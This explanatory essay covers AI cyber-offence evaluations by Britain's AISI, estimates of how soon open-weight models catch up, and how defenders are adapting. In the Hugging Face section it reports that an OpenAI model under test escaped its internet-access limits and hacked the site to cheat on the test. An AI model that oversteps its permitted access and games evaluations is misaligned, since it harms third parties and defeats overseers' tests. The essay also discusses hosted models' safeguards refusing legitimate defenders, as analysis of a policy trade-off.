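*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already set out a way to look for such preparations. It separates measures that change what AI can do, or who has it, from measures that reduce the harm once people have it, and divides the second kind into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. Hiding the staff's contact details is avoidance, because it makes the attempt harder. Requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files is defence, because it can make the attempt fail. Planting false documents among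 the real ones is remedy, because it makes whatever the criminal steals less useful. The framework helps find options, but it doesn't show which of them work.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

Britain's AISI tests hacking ability on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a deliberately vulnerable 32-step route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later found that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six attempts out of ten, up from three. An ability can therefore improve a lot without a new product release that would alert people to the change.

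AISI then spent five months designing and building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
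| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, which completes The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts |
| 3 September | OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, which solves Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and it solves Zero Energy in all 12 runs |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at breaking into a hardened network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the cost fell by about 60 per cent. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before on its networks.

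The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

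The absence of a security team may matter most. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than 15.4 hours, which would give anyone watching a reasonable chance to notice an intruder. But the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a company that checks its alarms only during office hours could miss the whole attack. Zero Energy suggests that strong settings are not enough if nobody is watching, but it doesn't show that good security is useless.

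### How much time is left?

Kimi K3 is one direct measure of the buffer. Moonshot released the model 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could also complete The Last Ones. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days after the model's release, and TechInformed confirms that it did publish them.

Kimi K3 was further behind Mythos Preview than a hundred days suggests. It averaged 17 steps, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. By that measure it was about five months behind. But a criminal may care more about the best attempt than the average one, because one success could be enough. If each attempt cost $46, as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, ten would cost $460.

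The same reasoning gives a rough date for an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra was unveiled on 3 September. Recent estimates of the gap in hacking ability, including Barry's, range from four to seven months, which would put the open-weight model between the following January and April.

| Gap today | Open-weight match | Time left on 5 December | Match if the gap halves |
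|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early January 2027 | 1 month | Early November 2026, already past |
| 6 months | Early March 2027 | 3 months | Early December 2026, already past |
| 7 months | Early April 2027 | 4 months | Mid-December 2026 |

Defenders probably have between one and four months, and if the gap has halved, they have at most two weeks. AISI has not yet reported testing an open-weight model on Zero Energy, so such a model could reach this level without anybody knowing.

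These dates are very uncertain. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that hosted ones had made since April. Developers can also deliberately widen the gap. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). But Toner worries that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Spending more on computing for each attack might have a similar effect, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the test's computing limit.

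Defenders have also already lost part of the interval. AISI published its results 89 days after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, half of a six-month gap. A company that waited for an independent test before asking its directors for money would have started three months late. But OpenAI had warned before the launch that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

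### What defenders have done so far

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action because they expected AI to transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning people. He thinks they should put less effort into export bans and strict safeguards and more into tightening security across government and business, which he expects to be "a heavy lift".

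Finding and fixing flaws has gone best. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne thinks AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

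AI companies have also helped defenders directly. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet to help secure open-source software. Anthropic gives approved security organisations a less restricted model than the one it sells to the public. Defenders still have to put in work themselves. AISI found some mistakes in its own cloud systems using leading models, but the methods that took more human effort gave clearer results.

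All these figures count the fixes that software makers issue, but they don't measure how quickly anyone installs them. Finding more flaws doesn't speed up installation, and a fix protects nobody until it is installed. A published fix can also help attackers because it reveals where the flaw is, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed. If an attacker needs two days to turn a published fix into a working attack, an organisation that installs updates after three days is exposed for one day, while one that takes 30 days is exposed for 28.

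The NCSC is now asking for a much faster response. On the day of the Zero Energy results, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised IT teams to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

The attacks came later than the warnings. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in September there had been no rise in attacks to match the surge in fixes. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the wide availability of agent frameworks, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

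None of the weaknesses these attackers used was new. This is partly encouraging, because ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the attacks. But it also means that the problem is fixing flaws rather than finding them. Organisations had known about these weaknesses for a long time and had not dealt with them, and another few months may not change that.

Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, whereas a hospital can't risk an agent switching off the wrong machine. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity expert, thinks AI will ultimately benefit defenders more. Both could be right, because Chismon is describing the present and Neuberger the long run, but defenders would still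 be more constrained than attackers over the next few months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Safeguards can hinder defenders. In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a security test got round the limits on its internet access and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Brian Williamson, a technology consultant, writes in an opinion article for the think tank CEPA that Hugging Face turned to leading hosted models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. He says it then got help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

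Williamson concludes that restrictions can leave defenders worse off while only delaying determined attackers. He has a point about the safeguards because, as Uren notes, legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's purpose. A filter strict enough to stop criminals will therefore sometimes block their victims too. It may still fail to stop the criminals, since the hacker in Addis Ababa got what he wanted by claiming to have permission.

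The case is weaker evidence against withholding a model's weights. The obstacle was refusals on a hosted service, which a provider could lift for a customer it had already checked. GLM-5.2 was also good enough despite being several months behind the best hosted models. That is a strong reason to let defenders have open-weight models of about that standard, but it does not show that they need the weights of the most dangerous model in the world, which every attacker would then have too.

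Williamson's account leaves some doubt about how much GLM-5.2 achieved. He credits it in one place with defusing the danger and in another with helping to investigate the attack, which is a smaller job. He also does not say how long the refusals delayed Hugging Face. The safeguards did real damage if the delay lasted two days while an intruder was inside, but a delay of ten minutes would have been only an irritation.

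Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more hopeful. He says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Insurgents had the same advantage over armies that had to refit thousands of vehicles. Software is easier to update than armour, because a company can send the same fix to every customer at once. But Hugging Face could run a large model on its own machines within hours of needing it, or at least quickly enough to be useful, and very few victims could do the same.

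### People and places that are hard to protect

A dental practice with no IT staff will not install every fix within hours. The NCSC runs the Cyber Essentials scheme to help organisations with the basics, and Toner suggests training and supporting the companies that run critical infrastructure, but both still require the organisation to act. For the smallest organisations, it would probably work better if suppliers installed updates automatically and shipped products with secure settings already on. Sandia's fertiliser had the same advantage, because it would have made bombs harder to build without farmers having to do anything.

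Fraud is harder to prevent because it exploits people's trust. The approval rule that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for sensitive files could also apply to payments. If Arup had required a second employee to confirm the transfers by calling a known number, it might have kept its $25 million. A business can adopt such a rule in an afternoon. A pensioner who gets a call in a grandchild's voice has no colleague to confirm the payment, so a bank has to protect them by delaying unusual payments, or their family by agreeing on a password.

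Hardening does least for the victims of fake sexual images. An offender needs only some photographs, and most people can't remove every photograph of themselves from the internet. The buffer has also run out. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues were already describing this as a harm that open-weight models had caused, and the old models still work. The remaining options are to punish offenders, take the images down quickly and support the victims, but none of these prevents the first image from spreading.

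In biology, the problem is instead that preparations are slow. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in the field, suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many diseases. She thought the buffer had already begun when OpenAI wrote that its Deep Research tool was close to helping novices create known biological threats. Much of it may be gone, since gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's best hosted model on practical laboratory questions in August 2025.

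A software company can update millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. A government that expects to have only months to prepare should start with masks and DNA screening, which it could have in place before a universal flu vaccine finished its first trial.
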